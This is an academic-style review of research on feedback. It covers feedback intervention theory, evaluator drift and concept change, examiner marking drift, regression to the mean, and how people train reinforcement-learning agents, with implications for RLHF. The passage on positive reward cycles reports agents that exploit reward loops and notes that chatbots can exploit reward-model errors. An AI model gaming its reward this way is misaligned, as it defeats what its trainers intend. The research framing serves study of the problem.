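Hattie and Timperley changed the meaning of one row of Kluger and DeNisi's results when they reproduced it. Kluger and DeNisi had compared feedback that included the correct solution with feedback that did not. Hattie and Timperley labelled the two averages as feedback on correct answers (0.43) and on incorrect answers (0.25), and concluded that feedback is more effective when it tells people what they got right. The original comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because a teacher who marks an answer wrong and shows the right one is also giving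 the correct solution.

Kluger and DeNisi found no evidence that feedback about success and feedback about failure have different effects on average. This is compatible with the harm from discouragement, because someone can report a failure without being discouraging, for example by saying "you made six errors" instead of "you are not suited to this job."

Follow-up work by Kluger suggests why feedback about success and failure might have similar overall effects. The better people did relative to their standard, the more pleasure they felt and the more they thought about things other than the task. The further they were from the standard in either direction, the more aroused they were and the more they thought about the task. A large success would therefore increase both kinds of thought. Pleasure might also help creative work while arousal hinders it, so the overall effect of positive feedback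 could depend on the task. Kluger and DeNisi presented this as a suggestion that still needed testing.

The difference between complex and simple tasks is the largest in the table, and it means that people struggling with a difficult task, who probably need feedback most, benefit from it least on average. A single measure of performance may also hide opposite effects. Kluger and DeNisi describe an experiment by Kairi (1996) in which people had to pick out one of three lights and move a finger to it. When an experimenter sat beside them, people took slightly longer to start moving but then moved faster. The delay was not statistically significant, but if it is real, being watched helped with the simple part of the task and hindered the part that needed a decision.

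### Measuring attention directly

The central claim of feedback intervention theory is about attention, but Kluger and DeNisi did not measure attention in their meta-analysis. They inferred where people's thoughts had probably gone from features of the feedback, such as praise. Praise might fail because people find it insincere or because it makes them satisfied with what they have done, rather than because of where it directs their attention.

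Several of their predictions also failed. They expected people to attend more to details on new tasks, but Schmidt notes that task novelty had no significant effect in the meta-analysis. Two years later, Kluger and DeNisi nonetheless wrote that feedback helps more as a task becomes more familiar. They also conceded that they had no theory of how tasks differ, and could not say which features make feedback work differently for tennis than for managing employees.

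They acknowledge a more basic risk, that the theory may be unfalsifiable. Attention to the self can harm performance on a hard task but improve it on an easy one, and attention to details can help a novice but disrupt an expert. So if feedback helps, a supporter of the theory can say that it directed attention to the right level, and if it harms, to the wrong one. To test the theory, researchers have to predict which level a remark will activate and how that will affect performance, then check where attention went.

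Schmidt attempted this in the thesis, using a typing task. About 145 students typed three extracts from a pamphlet about the dangers of lawn chemicals. After each of the first two, the computer showed some students their speed and number of errors. The experimenter also told some students after the first extract that their scores were "pretty high" or "a little low", and made a stronger remark of the same kind after the second. Some students received both kinds of feedback, some received only one, and some received neither. Schmidt predicted that the computer's figures would keep attention on the task and raise performance, and that any remark from the experimenter would turn attention to the self and lower performance.

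On average, neither kind of feedback had a significant effect on speed or errors. But the effect on speed depended on how fast people typed to begin with. Students who started above about 31 words a minute did better with the computer's figures, and slower students did better without them. Because that threshold was close to the typical speed, an average over the whole group would show almost no effect, even though the feedback helped some students and hindered others.

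Praise had the opposite pattern. By the third extract, fast typists who had heard praise were slower than those who had heard no remark, as Schmidt predicted, but slow typists did best after praise. Kluger and DeNisi's theory implies that thoughts about the self should most harm people who find the task hard, so the slow typists' result counts against the theory. Schmidt suggests that praise gave the slow typists confidence, which the fast ones already had. Critical remarks made little difference to fast typists.

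The students also answered questions about what they had been thinking. Those who received remarks from the experimenter were more concerned about what others thought of them, as the theory predicts, though mainly when they also saw the computer's figures. Contrary to the prediction, students who saw the figures reported less focus on the task's general aim than those who did not (3.2 against 3.5 on a five-point scale).

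These answers are weak evidence in either direction. Schmidt used two questions to measure attention to the task and two to measure attention to the self. If both questions in a pair measure the same thing, people who score high on one should score high on the other. Coefficient alpha, which is close to 1 when the scores match in this way, was 0.05 for attention to the task and 0.35 for attention to the self. Schmidt later recognised that one question about the task really asked whether people had used the feedback. People also had to recall their thoughts after they finished typing, and may not have noticed where their attention was while they typed.

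### Information as a rival explanation

Hattie and Timperley explain the same results mainly by the information feedback gives a learner. In their model, good feedback answers three questions: what the goal is, how much progress the student is making towards it, and what to do next. Teachers can give feedback at four levels, by commenting on the task ("this answer is wrong"), the process ("try drawing a diagram first"), how students monitor their own work ("how could you check that?"), or the student as a person ("you're a clever girl"). Hattie and Timperley regard comments about the person as the least effective because they rarely answer any of the three questions.

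On this account, praise is ineffective because it contains "little learning-related information", rather than because it turns attention to the self. In Hattie's collection of meta-analyses, praise had an average effect of 0.14, rewards 0.31 and cues about how to do the task 1.10. The later meta-analysis by Wisniewski and colleagues, including Hattie, also found that feedback with more information had larger effects.

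The size of these averages is doubtful. Hattie and Timperley put the overall effect of feedback in classrooms at 0.79, but the 13 meta-analyses they list have a simple average of only about 0.53. Wisniewski and colleagues point out that Hattie and Timperley's method weighted every meta-analysis equally, however many studies it contained, and counted some studies more than once because they appeared in several meta-analyses. Wisniewski and colleagues went back to the individual studies and estimated an effect of 0.48. These problems affect the overall figure more than the ranking, in which praise comes near the bottom by either method.

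The two explanations differ most clearly over harm. A remark with no useful information should make no difference, so a lack of information can explain why praise does little but not why some feedback makes people perform worse. It also can't explain why Butler's pupils did worse with a comment and a grade than with the comment alone, since adding the grade took no information away. Hattie and Timperley must add to this explanation, and they suggest that feedback works better when there is little threat to self-esteem because people can then pay attention to the feedback, which is close to what Kluger and DeNisi say.

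A lack of usable information may explain the results for complex tasks better than attention does. Hattie and Timperley quote the psychologist Raymond Kulhavy, who argued in 1977 that feedback on unfamiliar or very difficult material should have little effect, because students can't connect it with anything they already know. That would produce an average effect close to zero, and Kluger and DeNisi found one of 0.03. They would attribute it to thoughts about the self that use up mental capacity. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving people neutral, unthreatening feedback on a task they barely understand. If Kulhavy is right, the feedback should still help them little.

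## Studies of evaluators: how judgement shifts as work improves

Most experiments on feedback assume that the person giving it judges the same way throughout. But coaches and teachers often judge the same learner for months, and the way they judge can change in that time. Suppose a coach marks a typist's letters out of ten, and the typist's marks stop rising although she keeps practising. She may have stopped improving, but if she hasn't, the way the coach marks has probably changed.

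The coach may have become stricter, so a letter with two errors that earned 8 in January now earns 6. The coach may have started to care more about layout and less about errors. Or the coach may have the same standards but no longer be able to tell good work from bad, because the typist now types medical reports and the coach can't spot a misspelt drug name.

Evaluator drift is a change over time in how someone judges work of the same quality. The evaluator may become stricter or start to value different things, but struggling to judge harder work doesn't count as drift. If a writing coach marked letters in January and medical reports in June, someone could tell these cases apart by slipping a few of the January letters into the June pile. A coach who has become stricter will mark nearly all the letters lower than before. A coach who now cares about layout will mark some lower and others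 higher. A coach who can't judge medical reports well will give the letters about the same marks as in January. Reminding a coach of the old standard may correct drift, but it won't help a coach who can't see the errors.

### When bad cases become rare

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known evidence that people's standards shift. In the first experiment, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and said whether each dot was blue. About half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the range. That proportion then stayed the same for some students and fell in steps to 6% for the others. By the end, the students who saw few blue dots called some dots blue that they would have called "not blue" at the start. The other students judged the last dots the same way they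 had judged the first.

The effect was hard to prevent. It appeared even when Levari and colleagues told students that blue dots would become less common, and when the drop was sudden instead of gradual. It also appeared when they asked students to judge each colour the same way throughout and offered $10 to the five most consistent, though it was smaller among the students offered money. When blue dots became more common, students counted fewer shades as blue.

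Levari and colleagues then tested judgements closer to those evaluators make. Forty-eight students decided whether each of 800 computer-generated faces was a threat. As threatening faces became rare, students began to see milder faces as threats. In the last experiment, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. Some proposals were ambiguous, such as one to give people an itch-causing plant as a remedy for itching. For half of the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and these students became more likely to reject the ambiguous ones.

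A similar shift could hide a learner's progress. Suppose the quality of a class's essays follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and a teacher calls any essay below 40 poor, which is about 16% of them. The class then improves by 10 points. Only about 2% of the essays now fall below 40, but if the teacher's threshold has risen to 45, the teacher will call about 7% of them poor. If the threshold has risen by the full 10 points, the teacher will criticise as many essays as before and see no improvement.

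Moving the threshold isn't always a mistake. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones are scarce, but that police officers should not start treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. A teacher may have good reason to expect more of an advanced class, but the higher standard becomes a problem when someone uses the teacher's marks to decide whether the class has improved.

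None of these experiments includes a learner. Levari and colleagues varied only the mix of cases, and the dots and proposals did not change in response to the students' judgements. A teacher who watches one pupil improve might react differently, for instance by giving credit for progress.

### Whether evaluators hear if they were right

Research on visual search had found the opposite effect, that people usually become less willing to report a target when targets are rare. In a simulated airport baggage check, for example, people missed a much larger share of guns and knives when these appeared in 2% of bags than when they appeared in 50%.

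In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) traced much of the difference to whether people find out if their answers were right. They repeated the dot task online and analysed the answers of 51 people, who each did it once with feedback after every answer and once without. When the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in the 2018 study, but with feedback they called fewer dots blue.

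Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are answering "not blue" more often, and compensate. People with feedback can see that more of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they become more cautious. In a second experiment, with shapes ranging from bumpy to rounded, the concept widened only for people who did the version without feedback first. Those who had just finished the version with feedback kept the cautious threshold they had learned.

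The dot experiment also separates a changed standard from a harder task. Lyu and colleagues measured how well people could tell blue dots from purple ones, and how blue a dot had to look before people called it blue. The threshold moved, but people could tell the colours apart about as well as before. If the task had become harder, they would have done this less well.

Later studies support the role of feedback but leave doubt about how strong concept change is outside the original tasks. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a 2026 meta-analysis of visual search experiments, found that people reliably become more cautious when targets are rare and that feedback on accuracy increases the effect. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, people without feedback widened their concept slightly, but the change was not statistically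 significant. Dolan (2022) reports in *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin female bodies* that people also changed their idea of a normal weight when they saw mostly thin women's bodies.

Someone who grades essays alone rarely learns whether each grade was right. These results suggest that such a grader will become stricter as faults become less common, though perhaps not by much, if the change affects them at all.

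### Examiners over days and weeks

Exam boards look for drift because a candidate's result shouldn't depend on whether the examiner reaches their script on Monday or Friday. They usually check for it by giving markers some answers that have already been marked. *Marker effects and examination reliability* (Baird, Hayes and colleagues, 2013) describes how this worked in geography and psychology exams in England from 2009 to 2011. The chief examiner marked some answers in advance, and the computer system mixed them in with each marker's ordinary work. Markers did not know which answers these were or what mark the chief examiner had given. If a marker's scores on such answers move steadily away from the chief examiner's, the marker has probably drifted.

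Baird and colleagues found no evidence that markers changed during an exam season. Markers were less stable from one year to the next. In psychology, a marker's severity in one year did not significantly help to predict their severity in another.

Examiners' marking can become more accurate even when their severity drifts. *Changes in the severity of marking* (2009) analysed similar checks on a national writing test for 14-year-olds, comparing markers' scores with those of an expert panel. Most changes over the marking period were not statistically significant. On the shorter writing task, however, experienced markers had become more lenient by a quarter of a mark at the fifth check, and new markers by half a mark. Both groups had started out too strict, so the change brought them closer to the experts. The markers knew when they were being checked and could lose their jobs for marking badly,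 so they may have taken more care than usual.

The average effect of drift on results can also be small over several years. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, the scoring company Measurement Inc.'s summary of its own research, reports a cumulative effect of less than one point over three rounds of a test, on scales that span more than 400 points. But the essay results suggest that what scorers valued may have changed. Scorers became slightly stricter about some qualities of the writing and moderately more lenient about others, and those changes can partly cancel out in a total score.

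Averages can also hide changes in individual raters. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed raters of a national English writing exam from 2002 to 2014 and found that their individual severity and consistency were not stable. In an exam with hundreds of raters, some become stricter while others become more lenient, so the average may hardly move. When a learner has only one coach, there are no other raters to offset a change in that coach's severity.

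A drop in scores late in an exam could also mean that the later candidates were worse. One earlier study of clinical exams, in which medical students perform tasks at a series of stations, found that scores rose by 0.88% per station. Another found that they fell by 0.14%. Neither study could show whether the examiners or the students had changed.

Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, had examiners at a medical school score video recordings of students in between live candidates. Some examiners saw a given recording early in a session and others saw it late. The recordings scored an average of 19.9 early and 18.6 late on a scale from 6 to 27, a difference of about a third of the standard deviation of all the scores. Since the performances were identical, the examiners must have become stricter. But when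 Yeates and colleagues analysed every score from the exam, including those of live students, they found no steady trend.

Yeates and colleagues also tested for contrast effects, in which an examiner marks a candidate down after seeing several strong ones. This would matter for an improving learner, whose new work would be compared with their better recent work. Three earlier experiments had found moderate contrast effects, but they found none. They suggest that their exam's detailed scoring instructions may be one reason.

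Examiners in these studies saw one candidate after another and did not follow anyone's progress. The results therefore show how far standards shift with time, practice or tiredness, but not whether they would shift as a learner improved.

### Drift that isn't there

Rescoring only answers that passed before can make markers seem much stricter when their standards have not changed. Suppose that half of all answers deserve to pass, and that markers reach the right verdict 80% of the time. Researchers ask this year's markers to rescore 100 answers that passed last year. About 80 of these deserved to pass, and the other 20 passed by mistake. This year's markers will pass about 64 of the 80 and 4 of the 20, or 68 in all, even though they judge exactly as last year's markers did.

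*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows that this problem arises in practice, because testing organisations usually choose old answers for re-marking by their original scores. The usual analysis ignores how the answers were chosen and can report drift in either direction when there is none. Donoghue and Sgammato instead compare the new scores with the second scores that other markers originally gave to answers with the same first score. In the example, a second marker last year would also have passed about 68 of the 100 answers, so the comparison would correctly show no drift. Only this kind of analysis worked in their simulations.

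### Why criticism seems to work

The answers that passed by mistake are an example of regression to the mean. Because scores depend partly on luck, employees' ratings also tend to rise after a very low first score and fall after a very high one. Regression to the mean can also mislead evaluators about the effect of their feedback.

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes experienced flight instructors who noticed that trainees usually landed worse after praise for a very smooth landing and better after harsh criticism for a rough one. Decision Science News quotes the passage as an example of how managers overlook regression to the mean. Kahneman had encountered the problem himself while trying to teach flight instructors that praise works better than punishment. One of them objected that experience showed the reverse, according to Kahneman's autobiography, as recounted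 in OnlineStatBook's *Regression Toward the Mean*.

The instructors' observation was probably accurate, but it did not support their conclusion. Suppose a pilot's landing scores vary by chance, following a bell curve with an average of 70 points and a standard deviation of 10. The instructor praises every landing above 80 and criticises every landing below 60, but neither has any effect. The praised landings average about 85 points and the criticised ones about 55, while the landings that follow average 70 in both cases. Scores therefore fall by about 15 points after praise and rise by about 15 after criticism.

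The pattern will also look reliable to the instructor. A praised landing is better than at least 84% of the pilot's landings, and better than 92% on average, so the next landing will be worse about 92% of the time.

Regression to the mean can even make feedback appear to have the opposite of its real effect. Suppose that praise raises the next landing score by 3 points and criticism lowers it by 3. Scores will still fall from 85 to 73 after praise and rise from 55 to 67 after criticism. An instructor who trusts this experience will stop praising and keep criticizing, even though criticism makes the landings worse.

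The effect is weaker when differences in skill account for more of the variation. Across a group of pilots with an average score of m, if the correlation between one landing and the next is r, the expected score after a landing of x points is

$$m + r(x - m)$$

If landing scores average 70 and the correlation between successive scores is 0.5, pilots who score 85 will average 77.5 on their next landing. Regression to the mean disappears only if the correlation is 1, which would mean that luck played no part.

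It is less certain how often evaluators draw the wrong lesson. In *Punishment Without Cause*, Notz, Boschman and Bruning (2001) ran a field experiment in which subordinates' performance was entirely random, so neither reward nor punishment could affect it. The results only partly supported the idea that leaders would learn to prefer punishment.

An instructor misled in this way would still give the same landing the same score, so their judgement hasn't drifted, but they respond to the landing differently. If they come to rely on harsh criticism, their trainees may perform worse, because discouraging feedback was associated with lower performance in Kluger and DeNisi's meta-analysis. The instructor could test whether criticism helps by tossing a coin after each rough landing and saying nothing when it comes up heads. In the example where the remarks have no effect, silence would appear to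 work as well as criticism.

### People who grade language models

Changes in what evaluators value matter more for RLHF than changes in how strict they are. A rater who becomes stricter and takes two points off both answers in a pair still prefers the same one. But suppose a rater scores answers out of ten for accuracy and style. One answer gets 8 for accuracy and 5 for style, and the other gets 6 and 9. If accuracy counts for 70% of the total, the first answer wins by 7.1 to 6.9. If the rater comes to weigh the two equally, the second wins by 7.5 to 6.5. A stricter standard could still distort ratings of single answers, such as a thumbs up or down.

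Shankar and colleagues (2024) reported an early sign of such changes in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of developers grading a language model's outputs to build automatic checks for them. The developers kept revising their criteria as they graded, because reading the outputs helped them work out what they wanted. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and compare it to teachers updating a marking scheme when they see which mistakes students commonly make. They also expect a change of model to cause drift, since the criteria depend partly on the outputs people see.

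A revised list of criteria doesn't always mean judgement has changed. A developer who adds "no made-up names" after seeing a made-up name may have objected to them all along without thinking to write it down. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people expanded their criteria while they read outputs, and it asks how much of this is genuine drift and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs. To find out, researchers could ask people to regrade some early outputs. If the new grades match the old ones, people have only become better at describing what they already valued.

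*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* also found that lay users' criteria emphasised clarity, format and tone over technical correctness. Such users may judge consistently and still miss a model's technical errors once its writing is fluent. This would be a limit on what they can judge rather than drift, and researchers have tested for it by measuring raters' errors on a model's answers before and after training.

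By 2026, some developers of evaluation tools treated changing criteria as normal. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool that helps people derive scoring rules from examples instead of stating them at the start. Its design is based on the view that people discover their criteria while reading outputs, but it does not measure how far one person's judgements move over several months.

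*Who Drifted* (2026) tries to distinguish changes in a system from changes in its evaluator, but the evaluator is an AI judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. The researchers made a judge harsher by telling it to choose the lower score whenever it was undecided between two scores. They also replaced it with a smaller model. Developers who have kept an old AI judge can run it on new answers, but they can't recover a person's earlier standards in the same way. They can only ask the person to grade old answers again, and the person may remember them.

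Neither of these 2026 studies follows the same human annotators as a model improves, and Shankar and colleagues did not vary the model's improvement. A direct test would show one group of evaluators a learner who improves and another group a learner who doesn't, then ask both to judge the same piece of work. Studies of people training a virtual dog have come closer to this.

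## Experiments in which people train software agents

Before developers trained chatbots on human preferences, researchers had people train simple software agents, programs that choose a series of actions, by rewarding or punishing those actions. In these experiments, unlike in studies of examiners, the evaluator watches one learner over time and the researcher controls whether that learner improves.

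In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked online participants to train a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on any green ones. Participants watched the dog make the trip three times and gave feedback after every step, using a slider from −50 to 50. The slider's labels included a mild electric shock, scolding, doing nothing, praise and treats.

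Participants heard beforehand that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. On the first two trips, a bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them by a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. On the third trip, every dog took the detour. The researchers had programmed all of this in advance, so the feedback had no effect on the dog, and everyone rated the same first step of the third trip:

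| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People rewarded a step when the dog had previously done worse, and punished the same step in the other dogs. The difference between the "alright" and "good" groups was not statistically significant. Ratings varied a lot within each group, with standard deviations above 20. MacGlashan and colleagues do not state how many people took part.

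Feedback on an action is policy-dependent if it varies with how the learner has been behaving. This has the same effect on the learner as evaluator drift, since the same action may be praised one week and scolded the next. But the trainer may be following one rule throughout, such as praising whatever is better than the learner's usual behaviour.

### Judging an action against the learner's habits

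MacGlashan and colleagues propose that trainers' feedback resembles a quantity from reinforcement learning, the advantage function:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Q(s,a) is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the total it can expect if it also chooses its action in s as usual, which is the average of the Q values weighted by how often the agent takes each action there. The advantage is therefore how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that situation.

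Suppose that an agent can choose between three actions with Q values of 0, 5 and 10. If it nearly always takes the worst one, V is close to 0, and a trainer who follows the advantage function gives the middle action +5. If it nearly always takes the best one, V is close to 10, and the same action earns −5:

| Agent's usual action | V | Feedback on worst | Feedback on middle | Feedback on best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
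| Worst | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Middle | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Best | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

When feedback rewards only improvement, the best action brings no reward once it has become a habit. People can make sense of this, and Kluger and DeNisi even found somewhat larger gains from feedback that tells people how they have changed. But rewarding only improvement can mislead an algorithm that assumes each action has a fixed reward.

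Suppose an algorithm records the average feedback for each action and picks the action with the highest average. Early in training, it tries the middle action once and receives +5, then tries the best action and receives +10. It adopts the best action, and the trainer, who now expects it, gives 0. After two zeros, the best action's average is 3.3, below the middle action's 5, so the algorithm goes back to the middle action. The trainer can punish the relapse, but will have to keep reteaching the best action.

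The advantage function only roughly matches the feedback in the dog experiment. An alright dog that took its usual detour did no better or worse than usual, so its advantage was zero, yet it received the most negative feedback. Those participants had already given feedback on two identical trips without changing the dog's behaviour. They may have lost patience, or may have compared the dog with the route they wanted as well as with its past behaviour.

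### TAMER and COACH

The harm policy-dependent feedback does depends on how an agent uses it. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone (2009) introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, the agent learns to predict the trainer's feedback for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. After each reward or punishment, it moves its prediction for that action towards the number it received. It doesn't try to maximize reward over time, because Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's later consequences. When the trainer gives no feedback, the agent doesn't update its predictions, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

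Knox and Stone found that people with no programming skills could train TAMER agents to perform well, and that these agents needed fewer attempts than agents that learned without a trainer. They suspected that trainers would expect more as an agent improved, so they recommended learning methods that could adapt to changing feedback. They did not test whether trainers' expectations rose in this way.

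MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, for feedback that depends on the agent's policy. It makes no predictions about the trainer. Each piece of feedback f changes the policy's parameters θ directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The last factor is the direction of change that makes the action just taken more probable, and α sets the size of the change. Positive feedback therefore makes the action more probable, negative feedback makes it less probable, and zero leaves the policy unchanged. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy improves until no small change would make it better, though a very different policy might still be better. Trainers can't calculate the advantage, because it depends on probabilities inside the agent. They have to estimate those probabilities by watching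 the agent act.

MacGlashan and colleagues compared the two algorithms in a simulated grid like the dog's, running each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times. When the feedback equalled the advantage, as COACH was designed for, COACH learned better than TAMER, which failed to improve at all in 29% of runs, even after 100 attempts at the task. TAMER did slightly better when each action always received the same feedback, the kind it was designed for. The simulation doesn't show which is better for human trainers, whose feedback matches neither pattern exactly.

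### A reward that made a robot do worse

MacGlashan and colleagues also trained a real robot, a small wheeled base with a camera. It chose an action about thirty times a second, and the trainer rewarded and punished it with a games controller. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler ones but not the two that combined several steps, and it tended to lose old behaviours while learning new ones.

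To show why, they set up a case in which the robot had to stay put when it saw a pink ball and drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They taught a TAMER robot to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, which added up to a large number, and then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed. The trainer then gave it a single reward for staying, and it drove forward.

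Suppose the robot predicts a reward of 4 for staying and 3 for driving forward. It then receives 1 for staying and moves its prediction for staying halfway towards 1, to 2.5, so driving forward now has the higher prediction. TAMER lowers the prediction for staying because the reward, though positive, was smaller than predicted. COACH would have made staying more probable after any positive reward.

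Favourable feedback made the learner worse here because of how the algorithm interprets the feedback's numerical value, not because of any effect on attention or self-esteem. The evidence is limited. The robot trials were qualitative, with no statistics on how often each algorithm succeeded. The trainer was one of the paper's co-authors, who knew how the algorithms worked and deliberately used teaching methods that suit COACH, such as reducing rewards as a behaviour became established. A trainer unfamiliar with both algorithms might have found a smaller difference.

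### Loops of positive reward

Trainers can also cause problems by giving too much reward. Suppose a dog's owner gives it a biscuit for every step towards the house and ignores any step back. A dog that wants biscuits, rather than to reach the house, will walk back and forth forever because going inside ends the supply. Researchers call this a positive reward cycle, and earlier studies had found that agents exploit such cycles when they treat human feedback as a reward to collect.

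*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) used these loops to find out what people mean by a reward. If people intend rewards as incentives, they should avoid creating loops, or remove them when a learner exploits them. If they intend a reward to mean "that was right", a loop does no harm, because they expect the learner to understand what they want.

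In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on single steps by virtual dogs that had to reach a house along a path without entering a garden. Feedback from 36 of them made at least one loop worth repeating, by their own judgement of what a dog would enjoy. For example, a dog could take three steps along the path and return to the start through the garden. With feedback scored from −1 for a shock to +1 for treats, this six-step loop earned an average total of +1.20.

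People gave rewards in different ways. About 15 rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, while another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. A learner that interprets rewards as messages therefore also has to work out which kind of message its trainer is sending.

The loops might have disappeared as the dog improved, so Ho and colleagues programmed a dog to get better and had other people train it. Rewards for correct steps fell over time, but after seven days of perfect performance, people still gave about +0.43 for a correct step along the path. The circuit through the garden no longer earned a total clearly above zero, but shorter loops could still have earned a positive total.

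In a third experiment, 180 people trained agents that actually learned from their feedback. Some agents treated feedback as a sign of which action was correct, while others tried to collect as much reward as possible. People could teach both kinds to stay on the path, but they could reliably teach the whole task only to the first kind, because the second kept collecting rewards on the path instead of entering the house. Ho and colleagues found no evidence that people lowered their rewards when an agent exploited them. Two further experiments, including one that presented the learners as preschool children, had much the same result.

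These findings are also hard to reconcile with the idea that people follow the advantage function exactly. If they did, an agent could not gain net reward by stepping forward and back in a loop, because the punishment for the step back would cancel the reward for the step forward. People punish backward steps too little to cancel that reward.

Standard RLHF doesn't allow this kind of loop. The reward model scores a complete answer once, so a chatbot can't earn the same reward again by undoing part of its answer and repeating it. A separate problem is that the chatbot can still exploit errors in the reward model.

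### Do trainers taper their feedback because they are tired?

Several earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on. In one of them, an agent learned from the users of an online chat room, who gradually stopped rewarding it. Policy-dependent feedback would explain this, since trainers have less to correct once an agent performs well. But MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that the trainers could also have been tired.

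Fatigue can't easily explain the result of the dog experiment, because all three groups had watched the dog make two trips before the rating that mattered. Tired people might leave the slider in the middle, but that would not make one group reward a step that the others punished. The result is evidence that feedback depends on the learner's past behaviour, though fatigue may still have played a part in the longer studies.

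A trainer may stop giving feedback because the agent is doing well or because the trainer is tired. Making the agent behave worse when feedback stops could help separate these explanations, since a satisfied trainer should start again, while a tired one might not. *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar experiment with TAMER agents that learned to play Tetris. Some agents always took the action they predicted would bring the most reward, while others were programmed to choose worse moves when feedback became less frequent.

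Across all participants, the amount of feedback did not differ significantly between these groups. Knox and colleagues then looked only at people who had trained their agents well, since a poorly trained agent plays badly even when it picks the best actions it has learned. In that subset, agents that misbehaved when feedback fell received more of it, but the comparison was between 10 people and 16, and the result was marginal (p < 0.1). This is weak evidence that fatigue isn't the only reason people taper their feedback. Over the whole sample, the misbehaving agents also learned less well, so any extra feedback they received did not help them.

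Tapering feedback does little direct harm to TAMER or COACH if trainers stay silent more often, because neither algorithm changes the agent when the trainer gives no feedback. It does more harm if trainers keep responding but give smaller rewards, which can lower the rewards TAMER predicts, or if an algorithm counts silence as a reward of zero.

### What followed

Later researchers extended both algorithms to neural networks that learn from raw images. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) extended TAMER in *Deep TAMER*. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) extended COACH in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, and trained agents in Minecraft with 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback.

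Language model developers instead built on Christiano and colleagues' method, in which people originally compared short clips of an agent's behaviour rather than scoring actions as they happened. Arumugam and colleagues describe this method as inspired by TAMER, because both learn to predict human judgements. They add that it needed only hundreds or thousands of human judgements, but millions of practice steps by the agent. TAMER and COACH are therefore part of the history of RLHF, but they don't describe how developers train chatbots today.

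In *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020) ran six trials in which 900 online participants rated agents playing Atari video games from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent). Everyone rated a video of a moderately skilled agent right after watching either a beginner, an expert or another moderately skilled agent. In all three games tested, people rated the moderate agent higher after a beginner and lower after an expert. In further trials with Pong, the effect was not significant when the agent was close to fully trained, perhaps because it looked much like the expert.

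Yeates and colleagues found no such contrast effect among medical examiners, but the examiners had detailed scoring instructions, while Ramesh and colleagues deliberately gave their participants no guidelines. A contrast effect might also explain the dog experiment more simply. The detour may have looked good to participants just because they had already watched a dog walk through the green tiles twice, not because they were trying to reward improvement.

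Ramesh and colleagues then simulated trainers whose rewards shrank as an agent's best score rose. In the game Breakout, agents with ordinary rewards finished with an average score of 24.2. One steep cut in rewards halfway through training reduced this to 0.4. A gentler cut at the same point did no harm in any of the four games, and in Breakout the average was 40.9.

The harm was greatest when the simulated trainers changed their rewards often or steeply. The simulation multiplied the game's rewards by a factor that could fall close to zero, so it mainly tests how well an algorithm learns as the reward signal fades. The rating experiments measured how people's opinions shifted, not a factor of this kind, so the 98% figure does not estimate how much harm real trainers do.

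### What comparing two outputs cancels

Comparisons avoid part of this problem. If a rater's opinion of an answer is its quality R minus a standard c, the difference that enters the Bradley–Terry model is

$$(R(A) - c) - (R(B) - c) = R(A) - R(B)$$

When a trainer compares two actions, the trainer's standard cancels out, however far it has moved. In the case with action values of 0, 5 and 10, a trainer watching a poor agent gives the best action 10 and the middle one 5, while a trainer watching a good agent gives them 0 and −5. Both trainers prefer the best action by 5 points.

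The cancellation is exact only if the quality of each output is fixed. In a game, the value of a move depends on what the player does next, so a risky move may be a mistake for a beginner and the best choice for an expert. Q values therefore change as the agent improves. A chatbot's finished answer has no later moves, so this complication matters less when raters judge whole answers.

In a comparison, the rater must also judge both answers by the same standard. A rater who becomes stricter only about long answers will favour short ones more than before. Reading an excellent answer first can also make the second look worse, but developers can spread this contrast effect evenly by randomising the order. Turning separate ratings into comparisons afterwards doesn't correct for changes in the rater's standard. If one answer scored 8 in January and another scored 6 in June, the gap may come entirely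 from such a change.

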